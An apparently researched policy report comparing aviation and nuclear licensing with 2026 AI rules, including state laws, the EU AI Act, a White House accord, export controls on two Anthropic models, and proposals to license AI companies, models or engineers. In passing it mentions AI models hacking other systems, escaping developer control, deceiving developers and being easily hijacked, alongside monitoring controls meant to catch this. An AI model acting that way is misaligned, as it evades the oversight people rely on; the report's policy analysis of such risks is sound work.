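Barnett's studies don't compare flights on the same aircraft models, so poorer countries' older fleets could explain part of the gap. IATA's regional figures are a partial check on this. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines had about eight times as many accidents per flight, fatal or not, as European ones. The ratio was nearly five for jets and about 19 for turboprops, though the turboprop figure is based on only about one European accident a year. Africa's greater use of turboprops therefore can't account for the gap, although older aircraft of each type still might.

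The gap also reflects factors other than airlines and their regulators. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found that some regions were more dangerous for every airline that flew there, including those based elsewhere, which suggests that airports, air traffic control, terrain or weather played a part. *World Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) warns against assuming that an airline is as dangerous as its home country's average. Barnett suspects that wealth and culture both play a part, but he called the cultural explanation speculation, according to *Airline passengers in developing countries face 13 times crash risk as US* (2010).

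Crashes in rich countries are too rare to show whether one licensing system is safer than another. American airlines had one passenger death per 127 million boardings in 2007–2015, while the first world as a whole had one per 20 million in nearly the same years. But Barnett tested the differences among first-world countries for 2008–2017 and found them no larger than chance would produce. A few large crashes can create a sixfold gap, so a study of this kind could easily miss the effect of a single licensing rule.

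### Audited airlines and new airlines

IATA runs a safety audit of airlines' management and operations, called IOSA. The audit is a condition of IATA membership and voluntary for other airlines, and it doesn't replace a government certificate. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), airlines on the audit's registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, while all other airlines had 2.55. IATA (2023) also found a gap for the whole period from 2005, with rates of 1.40 and 3.49.

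The gap between the two groups could come entirely from the aircraft they fly rather than from auditing organizations. Airlines outside the registry mainly use turboprops, which had nearly four times the accident rate of jets in 2021–2025.

IATA also publishes rates for its own members, nearly all of which have passed the audit, and these allow a fairer comparison:

| Accidents per million flights, 2021–2025 | IATA members | All airlines |
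|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Turboprops | 1.16 | 3.70 |

Audited airlines still have better accident records, but the difference is small for jets. It is large for turboprops, where the other operators include many small airlines in poorer countries. An airline that can pass an audit was probably safer before the audit, so even this comparison can't show that auditing prevents accidents. Comparing each airline's record before and after it joined would be a better test. IATA has an interest in the result because it promotes the audit and wants regulators to rely on it.

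Fatal accidents are too rare to show whether audits made airlines safer. Unaudited airlines had a fatality risk of zero in 2024, lower than that of audited airlines, but 0.45 per million flights in 2025.

An older American study gives better evidence that the organization matters. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, new companies began flying jets. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that the risk of death per flight in 1979–1986 was twelve times as high on the new airlines as on the established ones. Airlines in both groups held FAA certificates, so meeting the government's minimum did not make them equally safe. But most of the new airlines had no fatal accidents, so their average reflects crashes at a few companies.

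Researchers have also studied whether airlines in financial trouble neglect safety. *Analyzing aviation safety*, a review by Oster, Strong and Zorn (2013), reports mixed results. Some studies found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents, mainly among smaller companies, while another found no significant link. One Canadian study found that small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents and lower profits. A regulator therefore can't safely treat profits as a sign of good maintenance.

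### Reactors that changed owners

Most American reactors once belonged to utilities whose prices the states regulated. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent companies. A sale changed a reactor's owner and often its managers, but not its design. Other reactors stayed with their utilities, which gave researchers a comparison group.

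*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several measures of safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest. This comparison excludes improvements that all plants shared, such as those from a new NRC rule. Hausman found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity, although some officials had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Her shorter article, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, says more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

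Her explanation is that owners in a competitive market have good reason to avoid incidents. A reactor that is shut down sells no electricity, and the owner can't ask state regulators to make customers cover the loss. This fits what happened at Millstone, where standing idle cost far more than the fines.

Hausman's study is probably the best evidence on organizations in either industry, because the reactor sales it examines came closest to changing one layer alone. But a sale brought new managers and new financial incentives together, so the study can't separate their effects. The companies also didn't choose their reactors at random. Like other studies of reactor safety, it had to rely on less serious events.

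*Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) reports that the sale of American reactors to new owners accounts for some of the rise in their reliability. Large differences between countries have persisted, however, which suggests that ownership is only part of the explanation. American reactors outperform those in other rich countries, including some that opened their electricity markets earlier. Benson measured how reliably reactors produced electricity, not how safely they ran.

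The contribution of INPO, the industry body founded after Three Mile Island, is harder to measure. INPO grades plants, and the heads of utilities learn how their plants compare with others. An executive with a poor grade faces colleagues who know that an accident at one plant could damage the whole industry. This is a plausible reason for plants to improve. But INPO covers every commercial reactor in the United States, so there are no plants outside the program to compare them with domestically. INPO was also evaluating Millstone and Davis-Besse while both declined.

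The effect of government inspections is hard to measure because the NRC sends more inspectors to plants it considers troubled, so a simple comparison would make inspections look harmful. The inspection cuts the NRC approved in 2026 could have helped measure it if the agency had made them at some plants first. Because the cuts apply across the industry, their effect will be hard to separate from that of other changes in the same years.

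### Improvements that did not come from licensing

Some of the most important safety measures in aviation have little to do with who holds a license. In aircraft that carry ground warning devices, Oster and colleagues credit the devices with nearly eliminating accidents in which pilots unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground. They also credit more reliable engines, better flight simulators, improved weather forecasts and careful accident investigations. Regulators helped spread several of these. The FAA, for example, required airlines to install ground warning systems, but that was an equipment rule and would have saved lives whether or not the government also examined each pilot.

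Other measures depended on cooperation. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, such as a suspended certificate. Licensing plays a small part, since avoiding a suspension is one reason to report, but the system works because the FAA agrees not to impose such penalties.

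In the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members studied accident data and agreed on improvements, many of which airlines adopted voluntarily. The team worked toward the FAA's goal of cutting the fatality rate by 80 percent, and American airlines far exceeded that goal. The team probably deserves some of the credit, but its share is hard to measure because airlines were also buying new aircraft and improving their training, and no similar group of airlines stayed out of the effort to provide a comparison.

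### Why pilot-error percentages mislead

Most accidents have several causes, so the high percentage of crashes attributed to pilot error can't establish that pilots are the most important layer to license, though people often argue that it does. In an example from Oster and colleagues, an engine fails during takeoff and the crew then fails to land the aircraft safely. Classifying that accident as an engine failure or a pilot error doesn't change how much safety depended on the engine or the crew.

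The percentage of accidents caused by pilot error can also rise while pilots improve. Suppose pilot error causes 60 accidents in one decade and equipment failure causes 40. In the next decade, with the same number of flights, better training cuts pilot-error accidents to 40 and better engines cut equipment-failure accidents to 10. Pilot error now accounts for 80 percent of accidents instead of 60 percent, although it causes a third fewer accidents than before.

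The layer blamed for an accident may not be the best one to fix. Accidents in which a pilot stalls a sound aircraft look like the pilot's failure, but they became much rarer in aircraft whose computers prevent stalls, without any change in the pilot's license.

The records are weakest where accidents are most common. IATA found that only 63 percent of investigations into accidents between 2019 and 2023 had been completed in line with the Chicago Convention. In Africa, the region with the highest accident rate, the figure was 19 percent. Any worldwide estimate of the share of accidents attributed to pilot error is therefore based mostly on investigations in countries where flying was already fairly safe.

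## What governments require of AI companies and models in 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union legally requires a company to get a license before it trains or releases an AI model. Their binding rules mostly require large developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report incidents. But in June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw two models from the public, and two weeks later it asked another company to limit the release of a new one. China comes closer to formal licensing. Since 2023 it has required companies to assess the security of many public chatbots and register them before launch.

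Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Whether a rule covers a developer can depend on its models or on the company itself. Model-based triggers are usually based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) used in training, and entity-based triggers are based on facts about the company, such as its revenue. American rules often combine the two.

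| Rule or proposal | Layer | Who or what it covers | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Organization | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOPs, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Organization | Similar to California's | Published safety framework, incident reports | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
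| Illinois SB 315 | Organization | Frontier developers | Safety disclosures | Passed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Organization | Providers of such models, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Documentation, risk assessment, incident reports | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Organization | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | Voluntary; first deadline December 31 |
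| Executive Order 14409 | Artifact | "Covered frontier models" | Government testing before release | Voluntary; details secret |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Artifact | Two Anthropic models | Removal from public access | Ended July 1 |
| FRONTIER Act | Organization | Large frontier developers | Independent audits, transparency reports | Bill in the House |
| Secure AI Act | Artifact | Models with specified capabilities | Government access | Proposed |
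| Anthropic's draft bill | Organization and artifact | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOPs and $500 million in revenue | Independent evaluation; courts could halt a model | Draft under revision |

### State and European laws

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they test their models, which capabilities they consider dangerous, and how they would reduce the risk. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, they must also publish a report before releasing a powerful new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. This is a little like the NRC holding Millstone to the design described in its license, except that no regulator approves the AI company's plan first.

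New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Both states put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power, but it never became law.

A compute threshold is easy to check but can miss dangerous models, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the 10²⁶ threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that this threshold might leave out some powerful models. Anthropic's own 2026 proposal set the threshold at 10²⁵.

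The European Union already uses the lower figure. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses "systemic risk", and the provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have no revenue test, so they could apply to a small company that trained a large enough model. Every provider of a general-purpose model, including those below the threshold, must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

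Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. A provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model. The power is therefore more like an airworthiness directive, which applies to aircraft already in service, than a type certificate.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that they agreed to set up:

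1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behavior during training and use, including whether it hacks into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Their commitment on boards is less firm. They "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

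Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the accord sets no date for the auditors' work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The accord is also not legally binding. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms similarly.

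The accord covers whether a company's management finds and fixes its own problems, which the nuclear regulator has been reluctant to judge. But INPO, the nuclear industry's private evaluator, works alongside a regulator that can shut down a plant, while the AI auditors work without such a regulator.

Two of the companies have gone further by letting outside evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* similar agreements with METR and three other organizations, which let OpenAI remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These evaluators are the closest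 equivalent in AI to the NRC's resident inspectors, although they work there by agreement and don't have the inspectors' legal right to be on site.

### The two models that Anthropic withdrew

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. That led to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the order set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies may give the government a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release.

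The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable, and Anthropic took both offline. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive a technology, and Anthropic presumably had no reliable way to keep every restricted user off a service open to the public. The models came back online on July 1.

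OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, but on June 26 it opened the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none would alone. The government was deciding which standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when it could be released to the public. OpenAI agreed to the request voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

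The GPT-5.6 release is good evidence for this view. The company had the model ready, held it back at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed, which is very close to how licensing works. But two cases in one summer are weaker evidence that this system will last, and the executive order gives the government no power to refuse a release.

In other ways, what happened fell short of licensing. A company that applies to the NRC or the FAA can read the conditions it must meet, and an airline that loses its certificate can appeal to the NTSB. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework for testing AI models but kept it secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on September 9 to publish it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release it.

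The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries mainly that secret criteria make favoritism easy. For example, officials could approve one political party as an early user and not the other. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". The center wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

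The Secure AI Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner, would require developers to give the government access to their most capable models, according to King & Spalding. The director of the National Security Agency would then share advice on any threats, but developers would not need approval or have to fix problems found in testing. The bill defines these models by what they can do, with no compute threshold.

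### Anthropic's proposal for rules like the FAA's

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger regulation than any of this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to airplanes and argues that the government should block or reverse the release of any model that fails safety tests. He had supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois because he thought the dangers were still too unclear for detailed rules, but by 2026 he thought they were clear enough.

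Anthropic published the details in its Advanced AI Framework. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic (2026) lists four risks that the developer would have to test for:

- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
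- automated research that could make the other three risks worse

The developer would run its own tests first and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then get the unredacted report and access to the company's most capable models, and would publish its own review. Anthropic expects companies to look for lenient evaluators, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. It also suggests exploring a license for them. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

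The framework offers several versions of the power to block a model. In the main one, an agency could act if:

1. the required reports or evaluations were missing
2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
3. the evaluator had too little time or access
4. the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards

The agency could then fine the developer, block it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also lists optional limits on this power. One would require the agency to go to court, and another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

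That last limit makes the comparison to the FAA rather loose. The FAA relies on aircraft manufacturers for much of the checking, as it did with the 737 MAX, but it can still refuse a certificate if its own engineers think the design is unsafe. The AI agency would have to wait for a developer or an evaluator to find the danger.

The proposal was still stricter than OpenAI's, which came out eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model's release.

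### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were working on their own legislation, and their first draft, the Great American AI Act, also appeared in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the 269-page draft covered subjects including cybersecurity and the workforce, and a group of House Democrats opposed it within hours. One controversial provision would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reported.

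In July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing a few congressional offices a bill based on its own framework. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. In *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, Rijo (2026) reports that the bill kept the 10²⁵ threshold and the $500 million revenue test and would let a court halt a model for 45 days.

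Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

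Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

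Critics also objected to how Anthropic's draft treated evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards or licensing requirements. The developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, a problem Anthropic had warned about in June.

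Hashim credits the draft for its rules on security and its treatment of automated AI research. He thinks a company wrote it to protect itself from an unpredictable government. That seems plausible, given what happened in June. If the draft had been law then, the Commerce Department would apparently have needed a court order to take Mythos and Fable offline.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He admitted that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Mowshowitz (2026) was not reassured, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would accept.

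### Would the rules protect large companies from competitors?

When an established company asks for regulation, people often suspect it of trying to keep out smaller rivals, which can less easily afford to comply. Anthropic answers that its thresholds exempt small companies. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup with $500 million in revenue. WIRED was less sure, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars and a few promising startups might meet the thresholds.

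The research test probably matters more for these startups. Under the June framework, a new company with no customers would be covered if it trained a large enough model and spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Such a company could afford an evaluator, so the direct cost would hardly keep it out of the market. But a delay in releasing its first model could hurt it more than it would hurt a company that already has several on sale.

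Other large AI companies don't seem to regard strict rules as an advantage. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would require outside evaluations every four months. That is some evidence against the suspicion, but it has little bearing on the leaked federal draft, which would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation.

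### No license for individual AI developers

No jurisdiction appears to license the individuals who develop AI. An engineer can train a frontier model, test it for dangerous abilities or approve its release without passing a government examination. None of the laws and bills described here would change that, and none contains anything like the NRC's deliberate misconduct rule, which lets the agency bar a dishonest employee from the industry.

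Anthropic's framework comes closest to imposing a personal duty. It would require each developer to name the corporate officer mainly accountable for carrying out its safety plan. But the officer would need no particular qualifications, and the proposed fines are based on the company's worldwide revenue, so the company would pay them.

Most of the rules about individuals protect them. SB 53 protects employees who disclose safety concerns, and the Great American AI Act would have forbidden developers to retaliate against whistleblowers. Anthropic proposes adding anonymous channels for reporting concerns inside the company. These protections may matter, since employees' complaints helped expose the problems at Millstone, but they don't require anyone to report a concern.

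AI developers can still be personally liable under general laws. Federal law makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly make a false statement to the government on a matter within its authority, if the statement could influence a decision. Prosecutors used that law against employees at Davis-Besse, who also did not need licenses. It could apply to an AI engineer who lied to a federal agency about a model's test results, even if the company had submitted the model voluntarily.

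## Licensing AI developers as people, companies or models

Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes. Most aviation and nuclear licenses have a rough equivalent in AI, but some of the matches are poor.

| License or order | Closest equivalent in AI | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Approval of a model before release | Partly: tests can examine a finished model, but its abilities also depend on the software around it |
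| Airworthiness certificate | Approval of each copy of a model | Poorly: exact copies behave alike |
| Air carrier certificate | License for a company that offers a model to the public | Partly: that company is often also the manufacturer |
| Repair station certificate | License for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model | Poorly: repair restores a design, while fine-tuning changes it |
| Mechanic certificate | License for an engineer who signs off safety tests | Partly: there is a signature, but no proven manual behind it |
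| Reactor operator license | License for the staff who train or run a model | Poorly: no small set of controls separates these staff from everyone else |
| Airworthiness directive | Order to patch or withdraw a model | Well, as long as the developer controls every copy |

Boeing sells its aircraft to airlines, so the FAA can give manufacturers and airlines separate duties. A frontier AI developer usually trains a model, runs it in data centers it owns or rents, and changes it whenever it chooses. Other businesses build products that access the model over the internet, but they can't inspect its internals. The developer is in some ways more like a nuclear utility, which runs its own plant under a license that covers both the company and the plant.

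Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, is closer to modifying an aircraft's design than to the work of a repair station. In aviation, a company that wants to modify someone else's design needs a supplemental type certificate, and must show the FAA that the changed aircraft still meets the standards.

An order to patch a model could work better than an airworthiness directive, because a developer that hosts its model can change or withdraw it for every user at once. Anthropic did this with Mythos and Fable in June. But the order would not affect copies that others had downloaded or stolen.

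### Licensing the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. They object mainly to compute thresholds.

Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. It works through a problem before answering and does better when given more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly trained with fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that would have brought it under California's failed SB 1047.

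Newer evidence supports them. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

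California's current law, SB 53, uses the same threshold. A company comes under the law as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold, according to the definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. But the company must publish a report before release only if the model is a "new or substantially modified" frontier model, as the National Law Review explains. A company could release a very capable model without that report if it had trained the model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

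The threshold can also miss models with weak safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the threshold would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. From 2027, California's technology department must report annually on whether the law's definitions need updating.

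Other ways of singling out models have problems too:

- **Pretraining loss** measures how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers base common limits partly on it. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Because it ignores reinforcement learning, a limit based on loss alone could miss models like o1.
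- **Dangerous abilities** are what regulators actually care about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding such an ability brought a model under regulation, developers would have a reason not to look.

Even counting computation is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation used to produce its artificial training data, or the computation used in a training run that failed and had to restart. They also ask what should happen if a regulated model designs a more efficient successor that falls below the threshold.

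They also argue for regulating companies because some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a valuable training method. It might also own a highly capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker one that has it, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart. A regulator that approved each model separately could miss these dangers.

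Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does next. A widely used AI service is more like the bank's product because the developer keeps running and changing it.

Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous year or plans to spend that much in the current one. The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update this test less often. Michigan's House Bill 4668 also has no compute threshold. It would cover companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to the Reason Foundation's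 *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

The main objection is that a dangerous model could come from a company too small to be covered. If training gets much cheaper, companies well behind the frontier might build models that help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They worry less about large companies dividing their spending among subsidiaries, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

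A regulator might also struggle to judge the companies it licensed. The NRC took years to act on Millstone's poor management, and an AI company may be even harder to assess from outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that this is difficult even when a company cooperates. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers. Some of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A license could give government inspectors a legal right to see such material, but they would still have to interpret it.

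A law could regulate both companies and their models. It could use a spending test to determine which developers it covers, then require those developers to get approval for particular models.

### Approving each model

Approval regulation forbids a company to sell a product, and sometimes even to develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, worked out how this might apply to AI, using the FAA's type certificate as the main template. In his scheme, a new Federal AI Administration would control each stage:

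1. A company reports how much computation it plans to use. Above 10²⁶ operations, it generally needs approval.
2. Before training, it describes the model, predicts how capable it will be at various points in training, and shows that its data centers are secure. It can't start without permission.
3. During training, the company checks those predictions. The regulator can pause training if the model is far more capable than expected. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on safety requirements and on tests for each.
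4. After training, the company runs the tests. The regulator gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them.
5. The regulator approves the model for specified uses, and keeps inspecting and testing after release.

The advantage of this approach is that someone other than the developer examines the actual product before the public depends on it. Starting the review before training also protects against theft, since someone could steal a dangerous model long before its release.

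But the tests are a serious weakness. Aircraft rules can be very precise, such as one Salvador cites that requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Nobody knows which test results would show that an AI model will not deceive its developer or help an expert build a weapon. Salvador says the main obstacles to his plan include the lack of a complete list of requirements and of reliable tests for them.

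The compute threshold is another obstacle. It excluded every model that existed in 2024, though Salvador expected the largest future models to exceed it. By Kaplan's account, it would also have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026. Salvador did allow the regulator to include smaller models with unusual designs, and he called for research into better filters.

Carpenter (2024) doubts that approval regulation would suit frontier AI if governments applied it simplistically. He identifies four problems:

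- It is hard to define the product.
- Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms.
- The risks may spread.
- Many different parties are involved in building and using a model.

Carpenter thinks better tests and experience with other AI rules could help with some of these problems.

Defining the product may be the hardest part of licensing an AI model. Every pill of an approved drug contains the same compound, but the same AI model can become more capable after approval if someone gives it better tools or more computing time for each task. A regulator could approve a model only for use with particular tools and within particular limits, as Salvador suggests, but it would then have to decide which later changes need new approval.

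In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) suggests that different companies could need licenses at different stages. Microsoft, for example, could need a license for a data center, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. This would help with Carpenter's last problem because each company would answer for the part it controls. Smith also warns that overly complex rules could protect a few powerful companies from competition.

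### Licensing people

The best argument for licensing individual AI developers is that it could help them refuse to sign misleading safety reports. If one employee refuses, a manager can usually find another who will sign. If only licensed people could sign, and any of them could lose the right to work in the industry for signing a false report, the manager would have fewer people to ask.

Such a license should work more like a pilot's than a reactor operator's, so that an engineer who left after refusing an order would keep it.

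As in aircraft maintenance, the rules could require a license only for people who give certain approvals, such as those who authorize a large training run, certify test results or approve a release. Other people who write code would not need one.

The lack of an agreed standard of competence is a bigger difficulty. A mechanic's examination can draw on manuals and decades of experience with what makes aircraft fail. Smith describes the science of evaluating AI as "very much in its infancy", and notes that developers still discover new abilities and safety problems after release. A government examination would probably test whatever the leading companies currently believed, which was also the flaw in the examination that the operators at Three Mile Island had passed.

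AI systems are also doing more of the development work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs. An examination for human programmers would cover a shrinking share of this work.

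That objection is weaker if the license covers only approvals. As machines write more of the code, it arguably matters more which person decided that it was safe to use. But that person would need enough time and understanding to check the work, or the signature could mean as little as it did at SabreTech.

Some measures would make people more accountable without an exam, so no one would have to decide what a competent AI engineer should know. A rule like the NRC's ban on deliberate misconduct could exclude people who lie to regulators. Salvador also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may fear losing valuable shares in the company if they speak up.

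### The case against any licensing

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, written when GPT-4 was among the most advanced models, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments could not enforce a license for long. Malicious developers would ignore it, so officials would have to monitor the world's data centers. That would get harder as training became cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44. They estimate that Falcon, then one of the best language models with publicly available weights, could be trained for less than $1 million. They conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most.

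Kaplan's disclosure strengthens this argument, because it suggests that some frontier models need less computation than outsiders had assumed. backslashN calls it bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. But frontier models remain expensive to develop, so a license could still cover the few companies likely to develop a dangerous ability first. Even a few years' delay could help if it gave others time to prepare. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack, in case dangerous models spread widely.

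Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that licensing would concentrate power. If thousands of products used the same few models, one security flaw could affect all of them, and a few companies would have great influence over what people read and say. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather have universities, companies and nonprofits build and test advanced models openly. Exempting small developers from licensing would only partly solve the problem of concentrated power.

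In the United States, licensing could also conflict with the First Amendment, which makes it very hard for the government to require permission to publish. Courts have treated some computer code as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled against export licensing of encryption source code in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

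Neither case settles whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody can read a list of weights that way. However, a model produces text, so a company might argue that blocking the model's release restricts speech.

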